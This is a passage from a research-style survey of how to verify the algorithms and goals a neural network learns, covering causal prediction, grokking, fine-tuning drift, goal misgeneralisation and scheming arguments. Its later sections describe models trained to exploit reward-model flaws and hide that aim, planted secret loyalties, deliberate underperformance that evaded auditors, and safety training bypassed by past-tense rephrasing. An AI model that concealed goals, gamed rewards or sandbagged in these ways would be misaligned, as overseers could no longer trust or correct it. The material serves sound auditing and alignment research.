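Causal analysis can still help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer an unfamiliar input correctly. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with a causal model of how the network reaches right answers and uses distributed alignment search to locate that model's variables in the network.

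In the sentences about Mary and John, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers copy its value from the new input into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. If those runs then give the answers the causal model predicts, the usual mechanism probably worked on the new input too, and the model's answer is likely to be right. If they don't, the model may have reached its answer another way.

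The experiments covered five tasks and ten kinds of change, such as adding typing errors or replacing dollar signs with lira signs. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten. On average, its AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. When names from another language replaced the usual ones in the Mary and John sentences, it scored 0.997, compared with at most 0.767 for the model's confidence in its answers. Probes trained on features with no known causal role often worked well on ordinary inputs but failed on changed ones.

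The advantage depends on having a good causal model. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the causal methods did no better than the language model's confidence, probably because the questions have little in common except their format. Some variables in early layers also predicted errors poorly despite a high IIA in swap tests. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the language model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

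These results are compatible with those on bracket strings, because the two studies predicted different things. Huang, Tao and colleagues read one model's internal state on the new input and predicted whether its answer would be wrong. Li and colleagues used only ordinary inputs and predicted which of many networks would follow a given rule. It is sensible to monitor a variable that drives the answer while a model runs, but even a pattern that has no effect on the answer can indicate what a network learned in training.

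### Use a mechanism to construct a failure

Investigators who understand a mechanism should be able to work out which inputs will mislead it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* for the mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines in fixed-width text. The model predicts where each line should end, even though the tokens it receives are not labelled with their lengths.

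The researchers found that the model estimates how many characters the current line contains and how wide the earlier lines were. Attention heads compare the two estimates to find how much room remains, and the model then compares that room with the length of the next word. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already contains 42, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum". The model represents the character count along a curve in six dimensions of the residual stream, and replacing the count there changed whether the model broke the line.

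Some of the heads that measure the line normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these heads sometimes attended to the symbols `@@` instead. Those symbols mark sections in files that list code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers then inserted `@@` into ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction that the line should end.

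They also tried 180 other two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or punctuation used as a divider. Strings that distracted the heads more also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This comparison makes the explanation much more convincing, because it counts against the possibility that any odd pair of symbols would confuse the model.

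A tester without access to the internals would have had little reason to try `@@`. The researchers had to observe where the heads attended on varied text to find the symbols, because knowing the mechanism was not enough. They then used their causal account to predict what would happen elsewhere.

### When correlation is enough

Correlation is enough for choosing among many similar networks if someone has already measured how comparable ones behave. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers with a score that is high when a network uses similar circuits for the same class in different styles of image, and different circuits for different classes. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unfamiliar style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a common measure based on activations. They prove that the ranking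 becomes correct with enough styles, but only by assuming that networks with higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles also have higher scores, which they support with experiments.

Investigators need causal evidence if they want to repair a network, because a predictive component may be doing harm. Someone who strengthened the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks could easily weaken the nesting rule. Investigators also need causal evidence if there is only one network, as with most large language models, because they can't measure a correlation across networks. Even with many networks, the correlation may break if designers select networks for the pattern or train them to show it. Causal tests should include interventions on inputs where the rival rules disagree, since effects on ordinary inputs can be a poor guide.

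Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, treat successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, since researchers could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it.

### When nobody can list all the rivals

For most tasks the list of rival rules will be incomplete. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a translation model in whose training data all doctors are male and no other men appear. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish might represent "doctor" or "male", and no training sentence can distinguish the two. A sentence about a female doctor could, but only someone who already suspected the confusion would think to test one.

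Lee and colleagues propose using a model's internals to raise such suspicions. If its representations of profession and gender overlap, an investigator can write sentences that vary one independently of the other, even if nobody has reported this kind of bias before. This is still mostly a proposal, and they judge that none of four common families of interpretability methods yet gives claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

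A list of rival rules can usefully start with rules simpler than the intended one. In one example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the intended rule accepts any number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, while a shortcut fits the training strings but rejects every longer string of this kind.

Designers can also find rival rules by training several networks with different seeds and settings, then searching for inputs on which the networks disagree. This would have exposed the first-symbol rule even if no one had thought of it. It fails when all the networks learn the same unintended rule, as the 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay did. A different architecture may help then. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the bracket strings, and every one rejected more than 60% of the separating set. Comparing a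 single LSTM with a one-layer transformer would therefore have turned up many strings that separate counting from nesting.

These methods can find some of the rival rules that were missed, but they can't show that none remain. The difficulty is greatest when the model is meant to learn a goal, because many different goals can lead to the same actions in training. When the model learns an unintended goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation.

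## Check that the algorithm survives further training

Every test so far applies to one set of weights, but developers usually change the weights afterwards. They train the network for longer, fine-tune it for a new purpose or reward it for better answers. During this further training, the network can switch to a different algorithm with no drop in measured accuracy.

### Why one solution displaces another

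Small networks trained on modular addition often memorise their training pairs first and only later switch to a general method, a delay known as grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat this as a competition between two circuits that both answer every training pair correctly. Higher logits for the right answers lower the loss but usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$. Gradient descent can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other, even when both fit the data equally well.

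The general circuit already gives the right answer for any new pair, so its weights don't need to grow with the training set. Memorising needs larger weights for almost every pair added. Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit contributes 100 to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ however large the training set is, while memorising contributes 0.1 per pair. Memorising then contributes less than the general circuit below 1,000 pairs and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the *critical dataset size*. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalties on both by the same factor, so it should not move the crossover.

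An experiment to check the premise compared networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the general method. To produce equally large logits, the memorising networks needed more weight norm as the dataset grew, but the networks using the general method did not.

### Losing a general solution

The theory predicts that if developers take a network that has learned the general method and continue training it on fewer pairs than the critical size, it will go back to memorising, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. The prediction is surprising because the network already answers every example in the smaller dataset correctly with the general method.

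They tested this by training one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continuing training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of those pairs. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but with the smallest subsets, accuracy on the pairs left out fell to nearly zero. The transition was sharp as subset size varied, and it came at the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. Many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried gave similar results.

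The critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that started from the general solution still had about 70% after continued training on only 800 to 1,000. Of 200 networks trained from scratch near the critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently because they had settled on a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

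Ungrokking is fairly easy to catch, because an ordinary held-out test exposes it. Developers who monitor only the training loss would miss it.

### The dispute over weight norm

The theory's weakest part is its reliance on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites two such counterexamples, one on modular addition and one on handwritten digits, in which the weight norm rose while the networks began to generalise.

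Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, extend the objection using *distillation*, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. Their teacher had learned arithmetic modulo 113, and the student had to learn it modulo 107. When trained on 20% of the possible pairs without the teacher, a network had not generalised after 30,000 steps. With the teacher it generalised quickly, even without weight decay, and its weight norm kept rising. They conclude that this refutes explanations based on weight norm. That seems too strong, because a teacher's probabilities carry information that the answers alone lack, and the critical size was defined for training on answers alone. Varma and colleagues had also allowed that something else, such as a built-in tendency of gradient descent, might favour the general circuit when there is no weight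 decay.

Manir and Rupa (2026), however, found in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* that five networks of the same width began to generalise at similar weight norms, although some took much longer to reach them. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They held the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of its usual value throughout training. The networks generalised at every norm tested, but the delay grew roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, so raising the norm by 10% of its usual value about doubled the delay. On this account, the norm affects when the general solution takes over, but not whether it does.

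This argument is mostly about how general solutions arise, and it doesn't undermine what was observed in the ungrokking experiment. But it is a reason not to use weight norm as a warning sign. Truong and colleagues worked mainly with a small MLP, and they report that layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, changes the effect.

### A rule that will not settle

In some tasks even a held-out test misses the change. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on the question-forming task that Li and colleagues also used, with 50 random seeds for each data mixture. A first-verb rule and a main-verb rule both fit all the training questions. Accuracy on ordinary sentences converged smoothly and stayed stable. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, accuracy differed greatly between seeds, and in some runs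 it swung widely long after accuracy on ordinary sentences had converged.

They measured the swings as the average change in separating accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\mathrm{Acc}_i - \mathrm{Acc}_{i-1}\big|$$

A run that goes from 0% to 80%, back to 20% and up to 90% scores 70 percentage points, while one that climbs steadily from 0% to 90% over the same three intervals scores 30. This scale has no natural cut-off, so the percentage of runs counted as "unstable" depends on the chosen threshold. Across datasets, runs that settled down always finished at either 100% or 0%, meaning that the model consistently applied one rule, whereas runs that never settled finished anywhere in that range.

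The data determined how often this happened. Besides questions, the training set contained statements that the network only had to copy. Some of these had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". Sentences like this favoured the main-verb rule, while simpler ones favoured the first-verb rule. More runs were stable when nearly all the copied sentences were of one kind than when the two kinds were mixed. With 10% simple sentences, the stable runs were split between the two rules.

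The variety of sentence structures in the training data had a separate effect on stability. Networks trained on very few structures were stable because they had memorised them, and they applied the right rule to those structures but not to new ones. Training was least stable with a moderate number of structures. With a large number, most networks settled on a rule.

Such a network might pass at one checkpoint only because of when it was tested. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training did not stabilize every run. Both rules may be present throughout training, with small changes in the weights determining which one produces the answer, so the swings don't prove that the network repeatedly builds and dismantles a mechanism.

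### The same heads in a different algorithm

A model's algorithm can also change while its most recognisable components stay in place. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without any change to the weights. In some small transformers it appears early in training and later fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in a two-layer, attention-only transformer.

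Each input shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character that matches one of them. Suppose that throughout training, character X has label 24 and Y has label 25. The network can copy the label shown next to X, which is in-context learning. It can also remember that X means 24 and choose 24 from the two labels shown. Both strategies are always right in training. The researchers distinguished them by swapping the displayed labels, so that X appeared next to 25. A network that copies then answers 25, while one that remembers answers 24.

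The networks first copied and later remembered, and the two strategies overlapped from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Both strategies used the second-layer induction heads, which do the copying and hardly changed during the switch. The first-layer heads stopped passing each character's identity on to the label after it and came to attend to their own positions.

Two experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved as they originally had at each stage, except before the circuits formed. When they instead froze the first layer at some checkpoint and let the second layer keep changing, the behaviour stopped changing. Someone who verified the induction heads early on and later found them intact could easily conclude that the algorithm had survived.

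The two strategies also helped each other. In-context learning did not emerge quickly on its own in this setting, because it depended on second-layer machinery that the slower strategy was helping to build. That may be why it appeared at all, even though it eventually disappeared with further training. In-context learning did persist when the displayed character was identical to the one being asked about, rather than a different drawing of the same character.

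### What persists in language models

These examples come from small networks trained on tasks chosen to make rival solutions compete. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of language models examine a single checkpoint, so researchers usually don't know whether a circuit they find exists at other points in training. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues studied this using Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They followed the circuits for several simple tasks, including the one with the sentences about Mary and John, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

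The results were more reassuring because components with the same functions appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, and the overall algorithm remained in place once it had formed. The attention heads carrying out each function could still change, with one head taking over as another stopped contributing. Circuit size also fluctuated, which is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that the number of heads changed while accuracy stayed constant.

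The difference may arise because ordinary text contains many separating inputs. A model that always answered with the first name in the sentence would soon make mistakes in training, whereas the rival rules in the grammar task all fit the training data. If this is right, persistence on common tasks is weak evidence about behaviour that the training data leave underspecified. The tasks were also simple, and a high-level description such as "find the name that appears only once" can stay true while the details of the computation change.

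During further training, the same computation can move to different attention heads, so an earlier swap may fail when repeated on the original heads even if the algorithm hasn't changed. Investigators need to refit the alignment map before they count a failed swap as evidence of a new algorithm.

### Does fine-tuning rewrite mechanisms?

Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's existing mechanisms. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, including some compiled from programs with Tracr. The original ability usually survived underneath a *wrapper*, a minimal change that altered how the network used it. Pruning a few components could remove the wrapper, and a little further training could bring the old ability back. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in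 which box. The original model and several fine-tuned versions used essentially the same circuit, and the fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled positional information more effectively.

In both cases the network could already do much of what the new task required. In 2025, Xu Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned language models on mathematical tasks that the original models did poorly. Fine-tuning kept most of the circuit's components but substantially changed the connections between them, which a list of components would not reveal. So fine-tuning seems to reuse what it can and rewire the network when there is too little to reuse.

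Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the right ones. In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in the ten language models they examined. The same year, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that it damaged earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did when both reached the same performance on the new task. These results about weights and behaviour are encouraging, but neither shows that the algorithms stayed the same. In the character task, changes in the first layer alone were enough to replace one algorithm with another.

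Fine-tuning can also destroy an ability. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi took a network that had mastered arithmetic modulo 113 and trained it on the same problems modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly and forgot the old one almost at once. When they used distillation, the network learned the new task while keeping near-perfect accuracy on the old one. Distillation seems a useful safeguard, but it may not preserve the original algorithm, because it trains the network to match outputs that a different algorithm could also produce.

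The wrapper result suggests that fine-tuning may leave an unwanted algorithm in place. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that safety training can fail after further fine-tuning on harmless data, or when a user puts a request in the past tense. One would expect both failures if safety training had suppressed the original behaviour without removing it. Investigators can test for this by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the network and a control network that never had the old behaviour on examples of that behaviour. If the old behaviour returns in the copy much faster than the control learns it, much of the mechanism probably survived.

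### Can the loss landscape give a warning?

It would help to have a signal that doesn't require knowing the algorithms. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests one. It measures how much freedom the weights have near the current solution. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the current loss, then for small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

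$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is *degenerate*, meaning that many changes to its weights barely affect the loss. With a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$, and the flatter loss $w^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the range of acceptable weights becomes 100 times narrower for $w^2$ but only 10 times narrower for $w^4$.

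In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this measure to study how a general solution gives way to a specialised one. They trained transformers to predict the next value in a series of data points. Each series was generated with one hidden set of coefficients from a fixed list. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates any coefficients from the data, and the specialised one is to memorise the list and work out which entry fits. With lists of intermediate length, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised list, so their errors on unfamiliar coefficients fell and later rose.

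The specialised solution has the lower training loss here, so its eventual victory is no mystery. The puzzle is why ridge regression comes first. In Bayesian statistics, a solution with loss $L$ becomes more probable, given $n$ examples, as this quantity falls:

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose the general solution has a loss 0.01 higher but a $\lambda$ that is 50 lower. Bayesian inference favors it up to about 55,000 examples, after which the difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but Carroll and colleagues propose that training balances loss against complexity in a similar way, and their estimates of $\lambda$ for the competing solutions supported this. They also cite work that used the same theory to detect induction circuits forming in small language models.

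A shift in $\lambda$ while the loss is steady is therefore a good reason to look inside the network again, but it doesn't show what changed. Removing leftover memorised answers could alter $\lambda$ without altering the algorithm that determines the outputs, and two different algorithms could have the same $\lambda$. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires sampling many weight settings around the current ones, and the result depends on how the sampling is done.

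The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* raises a more basic problem with inferring a network's algorithm from its loss landscape. It builds on the finding by Nanda's group that the general circuit for modular addition forms while memorisation still determines the outputs. One commenter objected that a network containing parts of both circuits is strictly running a third algorithm in its own basin, which is partly a disagreement about definitions. On either view, a competing algorithm can develop for a long time before it affects any answer, at least in networks with far more weights than the task needs. The post's suggestion that large language models behave the same way is speculative.

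### What to test again, and when

Developers who have verified an algorithm should keep the separating inputs, the pairs used for swaps, the alignment map and all the scores. They can then repeat the cheap tests after every change and the full investigation only when something looks wrong. The evidence above suggests a schedule like this:

| Change | Tests to run again | Reasons to repeat the full investigation |
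|---|---|---|
| More training on the same data | Separating inputs at several consecutive checkpoints, and the saved swaps at the last one | Separating accuracy swings, or $\lambda$ shifts while the loss is steady |
| Training on less data, or less varied data | Ordinary held-out inputs as well as separating inputs | Held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy holds |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Separating inputs for the old task, then swaps with the old map and with a newly fitted one | Swaps fail even with the new map, or the new task required abilities the model lacked |
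| New seed, size or architecture | Everything | Always, because the old map does not apply |

The first test is to run the model on the separating inputs, because this takes the least work. If the answers change, the model is using a different algorithm on those inputs, whatever the components look like. If the answers hold but the old swaps fail, the next step is to fit a new map on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. A new map that works suggests that the same algorithm has moved to other components, while one that fails suggests that another algorithm now gives the same answers.

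Frequent testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run independently at 20 checkpoints, will raise at least one false alarm about 64% of the time even if nothing has changed. The first response to a warning should therefore be a second test on new inputs.

Averages can also hide real changes. Biderman and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the overall loss curve was smooth even though particular skills changed suddenly. The changes became visible only when researchers separated the loss by type of example. Developers should plot a separate curve for the verified task and keep the task's separating inputs out of every later training set.

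## Apply the method when the intended algorithm is a goal

The tests described so far start from an algorithm that someone can write down. Developers of language models often want something harder to specify, such as a system that does what the user wants. A causal model of this goal could have three variables: $W$ for what the user wants, $R$ for the predicted result of each available action, and $A$ for the action whose result best satisfies $W$, but nobody agrees on what values $W$ can take or how to assign them. A programmer who asks a model to make the failing tests pass probably wants working code, but may only want the tests to stop failing before a demonstration. Two investigators who disagree about what the programmer wants will also disagree about whether a swap of $W$ succeeded.

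Even a successful swap would be weak evidence that the network has the intended goal. Suppose a rival goal is to produce whatever a human rater would score highly. Raters usually reward answers that give users what they want, so a network with this goal also needs to represent $W$, and copying $W$ from one prompt to another would change the answer as predicted under either goal. To tell the two goals apart, investigators need separating inputs, such as questions where a rater would prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". The network might also have some other goal, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and nobody can list all the possibilities.

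A network with an unintended goal, unlike one that counts brackets, may also have a reason to behave differently when it detects a test.

### The argument that training may instil the wrong goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the standard argument. It has three premises:

1. Some trained networks pursue goals. More precisely, they search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*.
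2. Several goals fit the behaviour that training rewards.
3. Training selects networks by their behaviour, and not by the goal that produces it.

It follows that training may produce a network with a goal other than the intended one.

The first premise is about internal structure. A network can score well on some objective without representing that objective. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because the people who designed it did the searching.

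For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing the goal "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward in training. The two goals lead to different actions in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

The third premise can be written as two nested optimisations. Let $O_{\text{base}}$ be the training objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the network's own objective, and $\pi_\theta$ the behaviour of a network with weights $\theta$. If the network pursues its objective perfectly, then

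$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training affects $O_{\text{mesa}}$ only through $\pi_\theta$. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that training rewards the agent when the lamp is on. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press buttons both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press, so the training environment contains enough information to identify the right goal. Training still can't distinguish the two agents, because they act identically.

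Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour a substitute goal. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors needn't work out how sweeping contributes to cleanliness, which saves computation. Once deployed, it might scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. The substitute may also be simpler to represent, though simplicity depends on the architecture and how the model is trained.

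A change in beliefs can also change behaviour, even if the goal stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well until it learns that this is false. An investigator who checked only that the goal had survived further training would miss this change.

### From "may" to "probably"

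The three premises show that the intended goal is not guaranteed. Hubinger and colleagues go further and argue that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong goal, because there are many more wrong goals than right ones. Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument about *schemers* in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer performs well in training to gain power later, which it wants for a goal that extends beyond the current *episode*, or round of training. Almost any such goal could motivate good performance, whereas a network that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, which holds, without assigning probabilities by counting, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

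Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A four-digit addition task has 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and one experiment trained a network on 992 of them. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers on the rest. If we predicted the network's behaviour by counting functions, we would expect it to fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise. They do so even though networks can represent functions that don't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data, and these networks often lay close in weight space to ones that generalised.

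Belrose and Pope conclude that counting provides no evidence about what training will find, because it treats every option as equally likely. The result also depends on how one divides the options. Counting "door" and "not door" as two options gives a very different answer from counting every possible object in the maze separately.

This is a strong objection to "probably", but not to "may". Networks that memorise fail on new inputs of the same kind as their training data, whereas an agent that seeks red things would succeed in new mazes with red doors. So the success of deep learning on ordinary test data doesn't show that training avoids errors like the agent's. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that performance often carries over to test sets that look fairly different. But most of Li and colleagues' one-layer bracket networks learned the counting rule and still generalised to ordinary new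 strings. We therefore need to measure how often a given training recipe produces each rival.

### One goal or many habits

Belrose and Pope also question the first premise. They argue that a network learns many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal when that is a convenient summary. A separate "goal slot", whose contents one could replace while leaving the network's skills intact, would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information useful for goals it doesn't have and couldn't specialise in the goal it has.

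They argue that even an explicit internal objective may not explain what a system does. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for $N$ plans, estimate how likely each is to cause a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the one with the lowest risk. With a very large $N$, they expect it to choose plans that exploit errors in the risk estimate, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This weakens the inference that a network containing a search will pursue its objective resourcefully in every situation. Never operating is still a failure, though, and one that designers would want to predict.

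The two views recommend different investigations. If a network has a single goal, investigators should look for one internal variable that directs its actions in many situations. If it has a collection of heuristics, they should find out which heuristic is active where. Both sides could settle much of their disagreement with evidence like this:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
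|---|---|---|
| Several goals fit the training behaviour | The goals recommend the same action in every training situation | Training includes many situations in which they recommend different actions |
| Training often finds an unintended goal | Many networks trained with the same recipe pursue a rival goal on separating inputs | Nearly all of them pursue the intended goal there |
| The network acts on a single goal | Changing one internal variable redirects its actions across unfamiliar situations | Each situation requires a different change |
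| The goal extends beyond the episode | The network gives up reward now for an advantage after the episode ends | It consistently passes up such advantages, even when it has no sign of a test |

The last row is the hardest to test, since a schemer that suspected a test would also pass up the advantage.

### Agents that pursued the wrong object

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, because agents received it if and only if they collected the coin. But the agents learned to go to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which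 an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agents had the goal of reaching the end or just a habit of moving right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of its average reward, so training on random levels does little to correct it. But its regret on the unusual levels is as large as possible, so the proposed method would train on them heavily. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.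 In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. Designers still have to include the separating levels among those the method can choose from.

Another approach is to make the agent readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees. In one task, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal, but the lava and the goal were always in the same places. The agent solved the task, but its tree showed that it had not learned to reach goals in general. After training with varied positions, it solved that version too, with a tree that people could still interpret. However, nobody can write a language model as a decision tree small enough to read.

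In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. To see which goals training had produced, they then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

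Nothing in training required consistent preferences between these objects, but the agents mostly had them. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

$$\Pr(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the other pairs.

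Training affected the agents' preferences in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour. A preference learned for the first target often persisted after training on the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. If both targets were red, for example, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the second target's shape. Reversing the order of training could therefore change its final preferences. Brown and Young built a model with a few parameters that predicts preferences from the sequence of training tasks. It also worked for kinds of sequence it had not been fitted to.

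This kind of measurement, which counting arguments lack, shows which of many compatible preferences a training recipe tends to produce. It doesn't settle the dispute over goals and heuristics, because the scores summarise behaviour, and a set of heuristics for different shapes and colours could produce the same consistency. The agents were also small image-processing networks in a toy world.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

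Better evidence for the first premise comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned only from reward and whose designers gave it no planning procedure or model of what its actions do.

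The researchers used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then examined how plans formed in the agent's internal states. To test whether the agent used these plans, they intervened on the internal states, which changed its behaviour. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting, as one would expect if it used that time to plan. The agent's planning procedure resembled a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the desired one until the two searches meet.

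The interventions make this good evidence that training on reward alone can produce a planner. But a mesa-optimizer also needs an internal objective, and having a plan doesn't show that the agent has one. The agent might represent its objective separately from its plan, or its weights might always direct the search towards target squares. Investigators could test this by changing the internal representation of the target and checking whether the agent makes a new plan for the new target. They would also need puzzles that distinguish "put boxes on targets" from rival objectives such as "put boxes on squares of this colour".

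### Audits of models with planted goals

Language models have no target squares, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted an unintended goal. In a 2025 blind audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing the aim, and three of them found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

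In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the first model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. In further training, they rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of these flaws. The model learned to exploit those five as well, which suggests a shared aim more than separate habits.

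After additional training in concealment, the model almost never revealed its aim in conversation, and the simple behavioural methods the researchers tried also failed. They got a better lead from a sparse autoencoder, which had a feature that was active both when the model exploited various flaws and on the invented documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer. The evidence is also correlational, so a stronger test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model stops exploiting all the flaws, including the five held back.

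For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

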